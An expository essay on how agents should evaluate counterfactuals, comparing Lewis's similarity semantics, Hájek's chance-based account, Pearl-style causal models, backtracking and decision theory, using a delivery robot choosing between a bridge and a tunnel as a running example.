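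Hájek didn't click his fingers at any time last year. Lewis's second priority for judging similarity is to maximize the region of exact match with the actual world, and the later the click, the larger that region is. His standard therefore implies that if Hájek had clicked his fingers at some time last year, he would have done it at midnight on New Year's Eve. It also implies that if the billions of other people who didn't click their fingers had all done so, they would have done it in unison, at midnight in Hájek's time zone.

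Radioactive decay makes the problem more precise. Suppose an atom of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, did not decay last year. Its chance of decaying in a given second falls slightly as the year goes on, so it is least likely to decay in the last second. Given that it decays at some point in the year, the probability that it does so then is about one in 32 million. Yet Lewis's priorities imply that if the atom had decayed last year, it would have done so in the last second.

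This gives the robot a bad estimate. This morning it left at 8:00 and reached its customer over the bridge at 8:55. If we suppose that it brought the parcel through the tunnel instead, the supposed morning matches the actual one for longest when the robot changes course as late as possible. So the robot would have crept across most of the bridge, turned round, and only then headed for the tunnel. A robot that reasoned like this would conclude every day that the tunnel was much slower than the bridge. The earlier answer of 8:40 depended on reading the antecedent as a departure at 8:00.

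Lewis could ask for a large region of match instead of the largest. Hájek notes that Lewis's own argument only shows that "a lot of" match is worth a small miracle. Departures at 7:50 and 8:10 could then tie, but someone would have to say how much match is enough. Causal models don't automatically avoid the problem either. In *Complex antecedents and probabilities in causal counterfactuals*, Lassiter finds that antecedents often give them too little information.

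### Flukes and patterns

In a 1986 postscript, Lewis considered chancy rather than deterministic laws, which bring back the problem of Nixon's button. After Nixon presses it, chance events might stop the missiles and erase every trace of what he did without breaking any law. That world would match ours very well, so it would count as very close.

Lewis called a fluke of this kind a quasi-miracle and said it makes a world less similar to ours. In a quasi-miracle, the chance outcomes are improbable and also look as if they conspired to produce a pattern. Improbability alone isn't enough, because almost any exact course of events is improbable. He treated Elga's egg in much the same way. *Counterfactual Conditionals* (Dohrn 2020) quotes a late remark by Lewis that such "funny-business" counts against similarity as miracles do. Lewis never gave a general test for it.

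Hájek objects that whether a pattern is remarkable depends on who is looking. He also argues that the proposal commits the gambler's fallacy. Suppose that 20 heads in a row would be a quasi-miracle and 19 would not. The proposal then implies that if someone had tossed a fair coin 20 times and the first 19 tosses had landed heads, the last would have landed tails. But the earlier tosses don't affect the last one, which would still have been as likely to land heads as tails.

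*Chances, Counterfactuals, and Similarity* (Williams 2007) offers a more objective test. Under this test, worlds are closer when their chance outcomes are typical, meaning random in the mathematical sense. A long run of heads is not random in this sense, regardless of who observes it. The test answers the first objection but not the second.

Hájek adds an argument that divides the universe into a huge number of small regions. On Williams's account, if you had blinked a moment ago, nothing atypical would have happened in the first region, or in the second, and so on. Together, these claims imply that if you had blinked, nothing atypical would have happened anywhere. But in a universe this large, that would itself be extremely atypical. An agent that reasoned this way would plan badly, because it would expect no odd runs of red lights over a thousand deliveries when it should expect a few.

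### Can we measure the distance?

Someone could leave similarity undefined and let context determine the ordering. That is enough for studying logic, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says similarity analyses were mainly developed for that purpose. But an unspecified ordering doesn't imply that any particular counterfactual is true, so the robot can't use it to work out how long the tunnel would have taken.

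The choice of ordering matters in machine learning. A lender's software might tell Nora, who earns $40,000, that she would have got a loan if she had earned $60,000. Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, point out that such explanations depend on which imagined cases count as similar enough to the real one, and that different choices can give contradictory verdicts. For example, the software might give a different answer if Nora's debts stayed the same when her salary rose than if they grew with it.

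Corrêa and de Oliveira (2022), in *Counterfactual Analysis by Algorithmic Complexity*, try to compute closeness. They represent the part of the world that matters to the agent as a string of 0s and 1s, and treat the agent's surroundings as a program that reads the agent's action and produces the next string. The algorithmic complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that produces it. They propose that the closest counterfactual state is the one the simplest program would produce.

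Measuring closeness by algorithmic complexity is at least a definite proposal, but no general method can compute that complexity, so a robot could only estimate it. The result also depends somewhat on the programming language. A more serious worry is that simple outcomes need not be likely. A very short program can print a thousand heads in a row, while an irregular sequence usually needs a long one. If worlds with shorter programs count as closer, then if someone had tossed a coin a thousand times, it would have landed the same way every time. Williams's test gives the opposite result, because under it such patterns make a world less close.

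*Distance Functions are Hard* doubts that looking for a measure of similarity is the right approach. If Lincoln had not been assassinated, he might have survived his wounds, Booth might have missed, or someone might have discovered the plot the day before. The post finds no principled way to say which of these worlds is closest to ours. It also describes a failed attempt to define when two mathematical proofs use the same ideas, which counted proofs as similar if small edits could turn one into the other while keeping it valid at every step. This definition counts unrelated proofs as similar, because you can add a completely different one-line proof to the end of a long one and then delete the long one bit by bit. The post concludes that the measure people want probably depends on what they value. One reader replied that AI systems with very different goals could still agree on a measure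 without any of them giving up much. Such agreement wouldn't make the measure a good guide to what would have happened.

### Chances at a fork

Hájek proposes to replace similarity with chance. A chance is an objective probability, such as an atom's chance of decaying within a year, as opposed to somebody's confidence that it will. He thinks of a typical counterfactual as a prediction made from an earlier point in history, and nobody makes predictions by asking which future would most resemble the actual one. His truth condition is

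$$A > C \text{ is true} \quad \text{if and only if} \quad ch_t(C \mid A) = 1$$

where $ch_t(C \mid A)$ is the chance at time $t$ of C given A. The time $t$ is the fork time, a moment shortly before A when things could still have gone either way. For the untossed coin, the chance of heads given a toss is one half, so "it would have landed heads" is false. The finger-click had some chance of coming earlier in the year, so "it would have been at midnight" is false as well.

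The fork shouldn't come too shortly before A. Schwarz borrows an example from Jonathan Bennett about the German army reaching Moscow on 15 August 1941. The army was far away that morning, so if the fork came then, only a freak quantum event could have moved the army to the edge of the city. Moscow would have had few defenders, and the Germans would have been baffled. If we want to know what would have happened if the army had reached Moscow in the ordinary way, the fork has to come early enough for the army to march there.

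The account also has a graded form, in which "If A were the case, it is $p$ probable that C would be the case" is true when $ch_t(C \mid A) = p$. Suppose the fork is at 7:45 and, given that the robot takes the tunnel, it has a 0.25 chance of leaving at 7:50, a 0.5 chance of leaving at 8:00 and a 0.25 chance of leaving at 8:10. The tunnel takes 40 minutes in today's traffic, so the robot would arrive at 8:30, 8:40 or 8:50. The claim that it would have arrived by 8:45 is false, but the claim that it would have had a 75% chance of doing so is true. Its expected arrival time is 8:40.

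These chances are the right weights for an expected value. If the robot used the probabilities of plain counterfactuals, it would give all three arrival times zero weight, because "it would have arrived at 8:30" is false, and so are the counterfactuals about the other two times. This is the same mistake as assigning a value of zero to a bet that is sure to lose about $100.

Agents usually don't know the chances, but they can average over the possibilities. Under a principle named after Brian Skyrms, the probability of a counterfactual is the expected value of the past conditional chance:

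$$P(A > C) = \sum_x x \, P\big(ch_t(C \mid A) = x\big)$$

If the robot is 60% confident that the chance of arriving on time through the tunnel was 0.9, and 40% confident that it was 0.5, it should estimate that chance as 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74.

### Are most counterfactuals false?

On Hájek's account, "if I had let go of the cup, it would have fallen" is false because there was a tiny chance of a freak updraft or of somebody catching it. He accepts that most counterfactuals people assert are false for similar reasons. But he says many of them are approximately true because the stated outcome had a chance close to 1, just as it is approximately true that France is hexagonal.

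Leitgeb (2012) avoids this result by requiring only a very high chance. But counterfactuals that each meet this requirement can together imply one that doesn't. Kocurek's *Does Chance Undermine Would?* gives an example in which the threshold is 0.999 and a coin has a 0.9999 chance of landing heads. The threshold makes it true that if someone had tossed the coin a billion times, it would have landed heads on the first toss, and the same holds for every other toss. Together these counterfactuals imply that it would have landed heads a billion times in a row, but the threshold makes that false, because its chance is about 1 in 10 to the power of 43,432. A robot would run into this problem much sooner. If each of a thousand deliveries has a 99.9% chance of going well, the chance that they all do is only about 37%.

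Kocurek also argues that plain "would" can't mean "would with chance 1". If nobody tosses a fair coin, you should be almost certain that it would have landed heads at least once if someone had tossed it a billion times. But you should be certain that it would *not* have had a 100% chance of doing so. You couldn't be confident of the first claim and reject the second if they meant the same thing. Kocurek concludes that most counterfactuals are unsettled, like claims about tomorrow's weather, and that an unsettled claim needn't be false. Hájek replies that claims about the weather will be settled tomorrow, whereas nothing will ever settle how an untossed coin would have landed.

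Kocurek seems to have the better account of how confident people should be. The dispute matters less to an agent choosing a route, because the agent needs the 75% and can leave open whether the plain "would" sentence is false or unsettled. Fernandes observes in *The Branchpoint Proposal and the Role of Counterfactuals* that philosophers usually defend a method of evaluating counterfactuals by showing that it matches intuition or English usage. An agent has more reason to ask whether the method leads to good choices, which depends heavily on the timing of the fork.

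### How early should the fork be?

Hájek allows the fork time to be somewhat vague. He suggests, as a rule of thumb, that people usually imagine a time when the antecedent was most likely to come true, but he doesn't build this into the definition.

Schwarz shows that one fork time may not suit every part of an unspecific antecedent. Suppose you would feel less tired if you had gone for a run at 7 am, and also if you had gone at 2 pm. The combined claim, that you would feel less tired if you had gone at one time or the other, can still be false, even though it seems to follow. Its fork has to come before 7 am to include the morning run, and at that hour there may still have been some chance of a midday headache that would have left you tired despite an afternoon run. By 2 pm that chance had gone, so it doesn't affect the separate claim about the afternoon run.

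An early fork can also let in mere correlations between the action and the outcome. Suppose there is a 50% chance of rain before dawn. Traffic is heavy with probability 60% if it rains and 20% if it doesn't. The robot's planner takes the bridge with probability 90% if it rains and 30% if it doesn't, and the route has no effect on the traffic. These figures reproduce the four probabilities for the robot's routes and traffic. For example, the probability that the robot takes the bridge and traffic is heavy is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.3.

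This morning it rained, the traffic was heavy, and the robot took the bridge. The tunnel would have taken 40 minutes, but the answer from the chance account depends on the fork:

| Fork time | Chance of rush hour, given the tunnel | Expected time through the tunnel |
|---|---|---|
| Before the rain | 0.25 | 25 minutes |
| After the rain, before the traffic builds up | 0.6 | 32 minutes |
| After the traffic builds up, before the robot chooses | 1 | 40 minutes |

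The first figure is the one evidential decision theory gave for the tunnel. Before the rain, taking the tunnel is a sign of a dry morning, and dry mornings have less traffic. Hájek's rule of thumb favours the fork before the rain, because the tunnel had a 40% chance then and only 10% once the rain had started. The second figure avoids this correlation, since on a wet morning the route carries no further information about the traffic. It is still too low because it doesn't account for how heavy the traffic turned out to be.

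A late enough fork removes the correlation between act and outcome. Schwarz discusses a scenario of John Hawthorne's in which an act is evidence that the agent has a fatal disease but doesn't cause it. Given the act, the agent's chance of dying from the disease is one if they have it and practically zero if they don't. The agent doesn't know which, but the act changes neither figure. Similarly, in Newcomb's problem, taking one box gives a 99% chance of the million if the fork comes before the prediction, but if the fork comes after it, the million is either there or not, whatever the agent does.

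So the fork has to come after anything that influences both the action and the outcome, which means the agent must already know what those influences are. Santorio (2025), in *Probabilities of Counterfactuals Are Counterfactual Probabilities*, argues for using the chance of the outcome under the counterfactual supposition of the act instead of the chance conditional on the act. This can be calculated by applying imaging to the chances from before the rain, which again gives 28 minutes. Imaging removes the correlation even when the fork is early, but it needs a closest tunnel world for every bridge world, so the agent still has to determine which worlds are closest.

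Even when the fork is well placed, holding fixed only the history before it can leave out later events that matter. Dorr (2024) gives the example of a fair coin that has just landed heads. It seems right to say "I would have won if I had bet on heads", even though the chance of heads before the bet was only one half. Dorr answers that context sometimes lets us hold fixed more than the history up to the fork. Suppose a lorry broke down in the tunnel at 8:10 this morning, which had a one-in-a-thousand chance at 7:55 and nothing to do with the robot. The robot should use that chance to plan tomorrow's trip, but hold the breakdown fixed when working out whether the bridge was a lucky choice today. It can hold the breakdown fixed only if it knows that the lorry would have broken down whichever way the robot went.

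## How does a causal model work out what another action would have done?

The robot can hold the lorry's breakdown fixed only if it knows that the breakdown didn't depend on its route. A structural causal model records that kind of knowledge before anyone asks a counterfactual question. Lewis couldn't use such knowledge to rank worlds, because he wanted to explain causation in terms of counterfactuals. Stern (2016), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs*, describes how several later writers, most of them following Judea Pearl, gave up that aim and started from causes instead.

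*Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022) uses a version of Pearl's definition of a causal model. The model has background conditions, which it doesn't explain, and other variables, which it does. An equation computes each of these other variables from its direct causes and from background conditions. If no variable causes itself, even indirectly, the background conditions determine the values of all the other variables.

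The delivery example with rain before dawn fits into four equations:

$$W := U_W$$

$$T := \text{rush hour if } U_T < 0.2 + 0.4\,W, \text{ otherwise quiet}$$

$$A := \text{bridge if } U_A < 0.3 + 0.6\,W, \text{ otherwise tunnel}$$

$$D := \text{the travel time for route } A \text{ in traffic } T$$

$W$ is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't, and $U_W$ is a fair coin flip. $U_T$ and $U_A$ are random numbers between 0 and 1. $U_T$ stands for everything besides rain that affects traffic, such as school holidays, and $U_A$ is the random draw that the robot's planner uses. The sign := means that the right side determines the left side and not the reverse, so rain affects the route, but sending the robot through the tunnel doesn't affect the rain.

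An intervention, written do(A = tunnel), replaces the third equation with "A := tunnel" and leaves the other three unchanged. With a rush hour on 40% of all days, each route averages 28 minutes when set this way. Imaging gave the same figures, but an intervention doesn't require the robot to rank any worlds.

### Infer, set, recompute

To find out what would have happened on a particular day, Pearl's method takes three steps:

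1. Infer the background conditions from what actually happened (Pearl calls this abduction).
2. Set the action by replacing its equation.
3. Recompute everything else, using the background conditions from step 1.

This morning the robot took the bridge and needed 55 minutes, which happens only in rush hour. The robot can't infer all the background conditions from this. Without a rain sensor, it should be 90% confident that it rained, because wet mornings make up 0.27 of the 0.3 probability of a rush-hour bridge trip. It can't work out $U_T$ exactly either. But traffic was heavy in every case consistent with the 55-minute trip, and the route doesn't appear in the equation for traffic. So when the robot sets the route to the tunnel and recomputes, it gets 40 minutes.

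If the robot's clock had failed, it would know only that it had taken the bridge. Half of all bridge days have a rush hour, so it would estimate 30 minutes for the tunnel. The same model gives four different times for the tunnel, depending on what the robot wants to know.

| Question | Chance of rush hour | Tunnel time |
|---|---|---|
| How long do trips take on days when the planner picks the tunnel? | 0.25 | 25 minutes |
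| How long will the tunnel take if the robot is sent that way? | 0.4 | 28 minutes |
| How long would it have taken today, given that the robot took the bridge? | 0.5 | 30 minutes |
| How long would it have taken today, given that the bridge took 55 minutes? | 1 | 40 minutes |

The robot has to make the inference before it changes the route in its model. If it set the route to the tunnel first, it could not explain a 55-minute trip, because the tunnel never takes 55 minutes.

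Sometimes the hidden condition is another agent's preference. In *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020) considered an agent that went through the one open gate and picked up a red reward instead of a green one. They asked whether it would still have picked red if the other gate had been open. Assuming that they couldn't rerun the episode, they trained one agent to prefer red and another to prefer green, and began with even odds on which type they were watching. After they saw it choose red, the probability that it preferred red rose to 99.6%, and the probability that it would also have picked red behind the other gate was 99.2%. These figures depend on the two reference agents, and Déletang and colleagues accept that such claims mean little without a suitable comparison group.

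### Why hindsight and foresight differ

Before it left, the robot correctly had no preference between the routes. The tunnel is 15 minutes faster on 40% of days and the bridge is 10 minutes faster on the other 60%, when traffic is quiet, so the two routes take the same time on average (0.4 × 15 = 0.6 × 10). After the trip, the robot can also correctly conclude that the tunnel would have been 15 minutes faster that day.

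*Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) distinguishes the effect of an action on a group from its effect on an individual whose outcome we already know. The tunnel would have saved the robot an average of two and a half minutes across all bridge days, but fifteen minutes on this one.

The robot can learn that the tunnel is better *in rush hour*, but it shouldn't conclude that it chose badly at 8:00 or that it should take the tunnel tomorrow. If it could check the traffic before leaving, it would take the tunnel on rush-hour days and the bridge on the others, for an average of 0.4 × 40 + 0.6 × 10 = 22 minutes, six minutes less than without a traffic report. Stern gives a similar example of an American football coach who watches the tape of a lost game and wonders what would have happened if he had called a running play. The coach may face the same situation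 again, so he should hold it fixed and look only at the effects of the call.

Some AI systems answer the foresight question when people are asking the hindsight one. Driving world models generate video of what a car's camera would show if the car followed a given course, and several developers have said that theirs can reason counterfactually. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) points out that these models normally receive only the opening of a recorded drive and the new course. A red car that pulled out of a side street later in the recording would still have done so if the camera car had accelerated. But the model never sees that part of the recording, so it may well generate an empty street.

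Zhang and colleagues staged 186 cases in a simulator, where they could rerun the same events with a different course. On their scale, 0 means that a video looks like a run in which the event never happened, and 1 means that it matches the rerun. Videos from two existing models averaged 0.38 and 0.31 on one measure of image similarity. When the recorded scene was moved into the new camera position and the same models only filled in the gaps, the averages rose to 0.70 and 0.67. Most of the improvement came from the recorded pixels. The other cars also followed fixed scripts, so the test doesn't cover how drivers would have reacted to the new course. Still, the models hadn't changed, so the lack of evidence from the recorded scene is a good explanation of their original failure.

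### What experiments leave open

Experiments are a good way to separate causes from correlations. Déletang and colleagues studied an agent that found a reward in a maze in about 99% of runs. In its training mazes, the type of floor always matched the reward's side. When the researchers chose that side at random, independently of the floor, the agent went to the correct side only about half the time, so it had mostly been following the floor.

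Even perfect experiments sometimes can't determine what would have happened in a single case under a different action. Let $U$ be a fair coin that nobody can see, and let $X$ be an action, either 0 or 1, that doesn't affect the coin. In one model, the outcome is Y := U. In the other, it is Y := U XOR X, so Y equals U when X is 0 and the opposite of U when X is 1.

| | Y := U | Y := U XOR X |
|---|---|---|
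| Chance that Y = 1 after setting X = 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Chance that Y = 1 after setting X = 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| X was 0 and Y was 1. What if X had been 1? | Y would have been 1 | Y would have been 0 |

No experiment on X can distinguish the two models, however often someone repeats it. The drug trial in which half of each group recovers has this structure.

The robot's estimate of 40 minutes is open to the same doubt. Suppose it had never measured traffic and had only recorded travel times on routes picked at random. It would find that the bridge and the tunnel are each slow on 40% of days. Those records fit a rush hour that slows both routes, but they also fit a city where cars crowd into one route or the other, so that the tunnel is always fast when the bridge is slow. In that city, the tunnel would have taken 20 minutes this morning. The company could find out which explanation is right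 by measuring traffic on both routes at once or by sending a second robot through the tunnel at the same time, but a doctor can't do the equivalent with one patient.

Experiments narrow the answer more when success rates are high. Suppose that in a randomised trial the robot delivers on time on 90% of days with its old software and on 95% with its new software. Today it used the old software and was on time, and we want to know whether it would also have been on time with the new software. The new software fails on only 5 days in 100. Even if all 5 fall among the 90 days on which the old software succeeds, the new software succeeds on 85 of those 90, so the probability is at least 94%. If the robot was late today, we can say only that the new software would have had at least a 50% chance of delivering on time.

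*What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (2012) studies which counterfactual probabilities one can calculate from the results of all possible interventions. For the others, the agent needs assumptions about the equations themselves. According to *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models*, knowing which variables affect which others only narrows down counterfactual probabilities, while adding constraints on the equations determines them. *Counterfactual Identifiability of Bijective Causal Models* (2023) examines the assumption that once the other causes are known, each outcome corresponds to exactly one background condition. Both models of the coin satisfy this assumption, so it isn't enough to choose between them. Adding the assumption that a higher U never lowers Y would exclude the second model, but experiments on X can't show whether that assumption is true.

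A larger AI model doesn't remove the problem either. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) recommends that when a system can't check its causal assumptions, it should report a range or its uncertainty instead of one confident imagined course of events. The robot can usually ignore this problem when choosing its next action, because models that make the same predictions about every intervention also lead to the same choice. The problem matters when someone wants to know whether a past choice was lucky or who is to blame for it.

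### The smallest change to a model

Pearl offered interventions in place of Lewis's small miracles. An intervention replaces one equation in the model, which Pearl called the minimal change needed to make the antecedent true. Everything that isn't downstream of the change stays as it was. If the model has a separate variable for departure time, sending the robot through the tunnel doesn't change its 8:00 departure, and nothing suggests that it would first have crept across most of the bridge.

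Von Kügelgen and colleagues report that Pearl also argued that the distance between worlds can be measured by counting replaced equations, which would make his account essentially equivalent to Lewis's. This measure depends on how the modeller divides the system into equations. Replacing the equation for the robot's movements leaves its planner unchanged, whereas replacing the planner's output would also change the movements of any other robot that ran the same planner.

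The two approaches do agree on counterfactuals with simple antecedents. Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, restate Halpern's result matching causal models without loops to rankings of worlds. A model and its matching ranking assign the same truth value to every counterfactual whose antecedent sets particular variables to particular values, such as "if the robot had taken the tunnel".

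They part over "or" and "not". Suppose there is also a ferry, and someone says that if the robot had taken the tunnel or the ferry, it would have arrived by 8:45. An intervention has to give the route a value, and "tunnel or ferry" isn't one. The philosopher R. A. Briggs proposed a rule for such cases:

$$[A \lor B]\,C \;\Leftrightarrow\; [A]\,C \,\land\, [B]\,C \,\land\, [A \land B]\,C$$

Here $[A]\,C$ means that C would hold if an intervention made A true. So the claim about 8:45 must hold for both the tunnel and the ferry. The last part of the rule makes no difference here, since one robot can't take both. On a similarity account, only the tunnel matters if the tunnel worlds are closer to the actual one. Briggs's rule fits the common reaction to "if we were in Rome or Baghdad, we would be in Italy", but Halpern and Pass see no clear justification for it and note that most authors reject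 an inference it supports.

Halpern and Pass's own stopgap is more permissive, though they admit it is somewhat ad hoc. It makes a counterfactual true if *some* way of setting the variables in the antecedent leads to the consequent. Then "if the robot hadn't taken the bridge, it would have taken the tunnel" and "if the robot hadn't taken the bridge, it would have taken the ferry" are both true, which no ranking of worlds allows. An agent can avoid the dispute by estimating the tunnel and the ferry separately, because a robot can't carry out "not the bridge" until it picks another route.

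Another difference appears when one counterfactual contains another. In Stern's example, a court orders an execution, the captain signals, two riflemen fire and the prisoner dies. Each rifleman fires only if the captain signals. To evaluate the claim "if the first rifleman had fired, then the prisoner would have died if the captain hadn't signalled" by interventions, we set the first rifleman to fire, so that his firing no longer depends on the captain, and then set the captain not to signal. The prisoner still dies, so the claim is true. The first rifleman did fire, but it doesn't follow that the prisoner would have died if the captain hadn't signalled, because without the intervention on him neither rifleman would have fired.

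Lewis's and Stalnaker's accounts rule this out, because on both accounts the closest world in which the rifleman fires is the actual one. Stern argues that we can accept the result and still rank worlds by closeness if we revise how we treat nested counterfactuals. The example also matters in practice, because a robot ordered to take the bridge does the same thing today as one that chose it, but only the second would have responded to dry weather.

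### Letting the past differ

An intervention that sets the crossing's travel time to ten minutes leaves the traffic as heavy as before, because travel time does not affect traffic. "If the crossing had taken ten minutes, the roads would have been quiet" still sounds true because the speaker is backtracking, which means she keeps all four equations and changes the background conditions until the crossing takes ten minutes.

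Von Kügelgen and colleagues turn this into a procedure. They assign a probability $P_B(u^* \mid u)$ to each alternative setting $u^*$ of the background conditions, given the actual setting $u$. The probability is usually higher for settings closer to the actual one. The agent discards the settings that don't make the antecedent true and recomputes the outcome under those that remain. In their example, the equations are X := U_X, Y := X + U_Y and Z := X + Y + U_Z, and the observed values are X = 1, Y = 2 and Z = 2, so U_X, U_Y and U_Z were 1, 1 and −1. If an intervention had set Y to 3, X would have stayed at 1 and Z would have been 1 + 3 − 1 = 3. With backtracking, a change in the background conditions has to account for the higher Y. If U_Y had been higher by one, Z would again have been 3. If U_X had been higher by one instead, X would have been 2 and Z would have been 4. If the increase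 had been split equally between U_X and U_Y, Z would have been 3.5.

How long the robot's tunnel trip would have taken also depends on why it would have chosen the tunnel. Suppose the robot knows that this morning was wet. If the planner's random draw had been different, the robot would have met the same traffic and needed 40 minutes. But dry weather could also have sent it through the tunnel. On a wet morning with rush-hour traffic, $U_T$ lies between 0 and 0.6, and on a dry morning only values below 0.2 produce rush-hour traffic. If the morning had been dry, there would therefore have been a one in three chance of rush-hour traffic, and the tunnel would have taken about 27 minutes on average. Von Kügelgen and colleagues also mention the extreme option of drawing all the background conditions afresh and ignoring what actually happened. That gives 25 minutes, the same as conditioning on the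 tunnel.

So backtracking can make the tunnel look better because of weather that the robot can't influence, which makes it a poor guide to choosing a route. An agent also can't use backtracking counterfactuals to distinguish causes from effects. Von Kügelgen and colleagues give three models that agree on every backtracking counterfactual, even though X causes Y in the first, Y causes X in the second, and both have a common cause in the third. An agent that relied on backtracking alone could not work out whether moving a barometer's needle would cause a storm.

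Backtracking is the right method when someone wants to know how a different result would have come about. A mechanic who wonders what would have been different if the engine had started is looking for a cause, and an intervention on the engine would leave every possible cause unchanged. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* offers the method as a complement to interventions for this reason. *Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations* (2023) presents it as an advantage that the imagined case still obeys the causal laws. This helps a lender explain a refusal by describing a realistic applicant who would have got the loan. But a refused applicant who asks what to do next needs to know the effects of raising her income, including those on her savings.

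An agent can also mix the two methods. Halpern and Pass show that on an account that permits backtracking, the agent can block it by adding to the antecedent that the background conditions were as they actually were. The agent can also do this for only some of the conditions. If the robot holds the weather and traffic fixed and lets only the planner's draw vary, it gets 40 minutes again.

### One instruction, four readings

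People who give instructions rarely say which kind of counterfactual they mean. In an example from discussions of AI safety, a man is on trial for murder. A journalist testifying blurts out that he took part in a gang brawl, and the judge tells the jury to reason as if he hadn't. The brawl would be strong evidence of bad character and therefore of guilt. The jurors have also seen the man's gang tattoo, and they know that everyone in the gang took part.

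A juror who reads the instruction causally sets "took part in the brawl" to false and leaves its causes unchanged. He still remembers what the journalist and the judge said, so he has to explain why they talked about something that never happened. Suppose an honest mistake would lead to such remarks in one trial in 10,000, and a plot to frame the defendant would do so in one in 1,000. Then he should be about 91% confident that there is a plot. He acquits, because nobody would need to frame a guilty man. He also has to believe that the defendant didn't fight, even though he belongs to a gang whose members all fought.

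On an evidential reading, the juror treats the man's absence from the brawl as evidence and revises his beliefs about its causes too. He concludes that the man isn't in the gang. That leaves the tattoo unexplained, so the juror may have to imagine that someone tattooed the man in his sleep, in addition to imagining the plot. Because he has had to imagine such unlikely events, the juror probably acquits again.

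A closest-world reading lets the juror set aside some of what he saw and heard. In the most ordinary world where the man stayed out of the brawl, the man has no tattoo and the journalist never mentions one. The juror decides on the remaining evidence and may well convict.

The closest-model reading is for a juror who knows too much to simply set the brawl aside. Suppose he is an old friend of the defendant who watched the brawl and has discussed it with him for years. He can't remove the brawl from his beliefs without also discarding much of what he knows about his own life. Instead, he reasons from the beliefs of a juror who had never met the defendant, with the brawl left out. This also excludes everything else he knows as a friend, so if his private memories favour the defendant, he might convict on this reading and acquit on the previous one.

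The causal reading leads to a plot because the juror works in the wrong order, changing the model first and then trying to explain the remarks within it. With Pearl's three steps, he would first infer that the man was in the brawl, which explains the remarks, and only then set that to false. The remarks would then disappear, so he would need no plot to explain them. The tattoo would remain, because gang membership is a cause of taking part in the brawl. But if people join the gang *by* fighting in the brawl, the causal arrow points the other way and the tattoo would disappear too. The judge wants a fair trial and presumably doesn't care which way the arrow points, so even a juror who follows the right procedure needs some idea of what the instruction is for.

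### Alternatives the agent could have carried out

A causal model allows an intervention on any variable it explains, including ones the agent can't set. Halpern and Pass imagine Bob in a room with a bomb that a secret 100-digit code would defuse. Bob runs away and the bomb explodes. On an influential definition of causation by Halpern and Pearl, his running away caused the explosion, because the bomb wouldn't have gone off if he had stayed and entered the right code. This seems unfair to Bob if he didn't know the code, but it would seem much more reasonable if the code had only one digit.

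*A Resource-Aware Structural Causal Semantics for Feasibility Analysis of Counterfactuals* (Chakraborty, Pym and Caulfield, 2026) describes a similar problem in the human supervision of automated systems. An alarm sounds, but the system acts before its supervisor can respond, and something bad happens. The model correctly implies that aborting would have prevented this, but the supervisor had no time to abort. An investigator who considers only what aborting would have done will blame the supervisor, when the fault lies with whoever decided how long the supervisor had to respond.

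Their remedy keeps the causal model but restricts the alternatives. An agent could have prevented an outcome only if it could have carried out, in order, a sequence of actions that would have prevented it. Each action must set a variable that the agent controls. The agent must also have the time, money or other resources the action requires, and the action must be available given the rules and what the agent can observe at that point. If every action requires no resources and is always available, this reduces to ordinary interventions on the variables that the agent controls.

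They apply this to a system that pauses only if at least *k* of *n* people approve. Setting "paused" to true prevents a loss, but nobody controls that variable directly. When *k* is greater than one, no single person could have prevented the loss. Any *k* of them could have prevented it together, but only while approvals were still open and only if each had the means to approve.

Checking whether a given sequence would have worked is easy, since a computer can run through it step by step. Finding one that would have worked can be much harder, because even twenty yes-or-no settings allow about a million combinations. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that deciding whether any sequence up to a given length would have worked is NP-complete, which means no known method is fast in every case.

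The robot has only two routes to check, but the restriction still affects what it should learn. Suppose the tunnel requires a permit and the company had let the robot's permit lapse. The tunnel would still have taken 40 minutes this morning. The fifteen minutes the robot lost are then a reason for the company to renew the permit, not for the robot to change how it picks its route.

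## What stays fixed if the past already settles the action?

The robot's planner has so far used a random draw, so the same morning could have ended in either route. Suppose the company replaces the draw with deterministic code that reads the forecast, the date and the battery level, and always gives the same route for the same input. This morning it gave the bridge. To imagine the robot in the tunnel instead, we have to imagine different code, different input or a computer error.

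People may be in the same position. If the laws of nature are deterministic, a world in which you act differently must have a different past or different laws. Lewis's account takes the second option by allowing small miracles. You don't seem to influence either the past or the laws, yet you can't hold both fixed while you imagine a different choice. Schwarz explains in *Decision-making under determinism* that facts outside your control can together imply a fact within your control.

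An intervention avoids the contradiction by replacing the planner's equation, which means supposing that the planner ignored its code this one time. This supposition doesn't distort the robot's estimates of travel times, because the traffic doesn't depend on why the robot is in the tunnel, but it can distort estimates of outcomes that depend on what the robot's code and input imply.

### A bet on the past

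Arif Ahmed, a philosopher who defends EDT, constructed a case of this kind in *Causal Decision Theory is false*. Suzie is certain of determinism and must choose between two bets on P, the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws of nature, determines that she now lowers her hand. She raises her hand to take bet 1 and lowers it to take bet 2.

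| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| Bet 2 | wins $1 | loses $10 |

If Suzie takes bet 2, the past determined that she would, so P is true and she wins $1. If she takes bet 1, P is false and she loses $1. She knows this before she chooses, so if she follows EDT, she values bet 1 at −$1 and bet 2 at $1, and takes bet 2.

An agent that follows CDT and holds the past fixed uses the same probability $p$ for P in both sums:

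$$EV_{\text{CDT}}(\text{bet 1}) = 10p - (1-p) = 11p - 1$$

$$EV_{\text{CDT}}(\text{bet 2}) = p - 10(1-p) = 11p - 10$$

Bet 1 is $9 better whatever $p$ is, so the agent takes bet 1 and loses a dollar each time it faces the choice.

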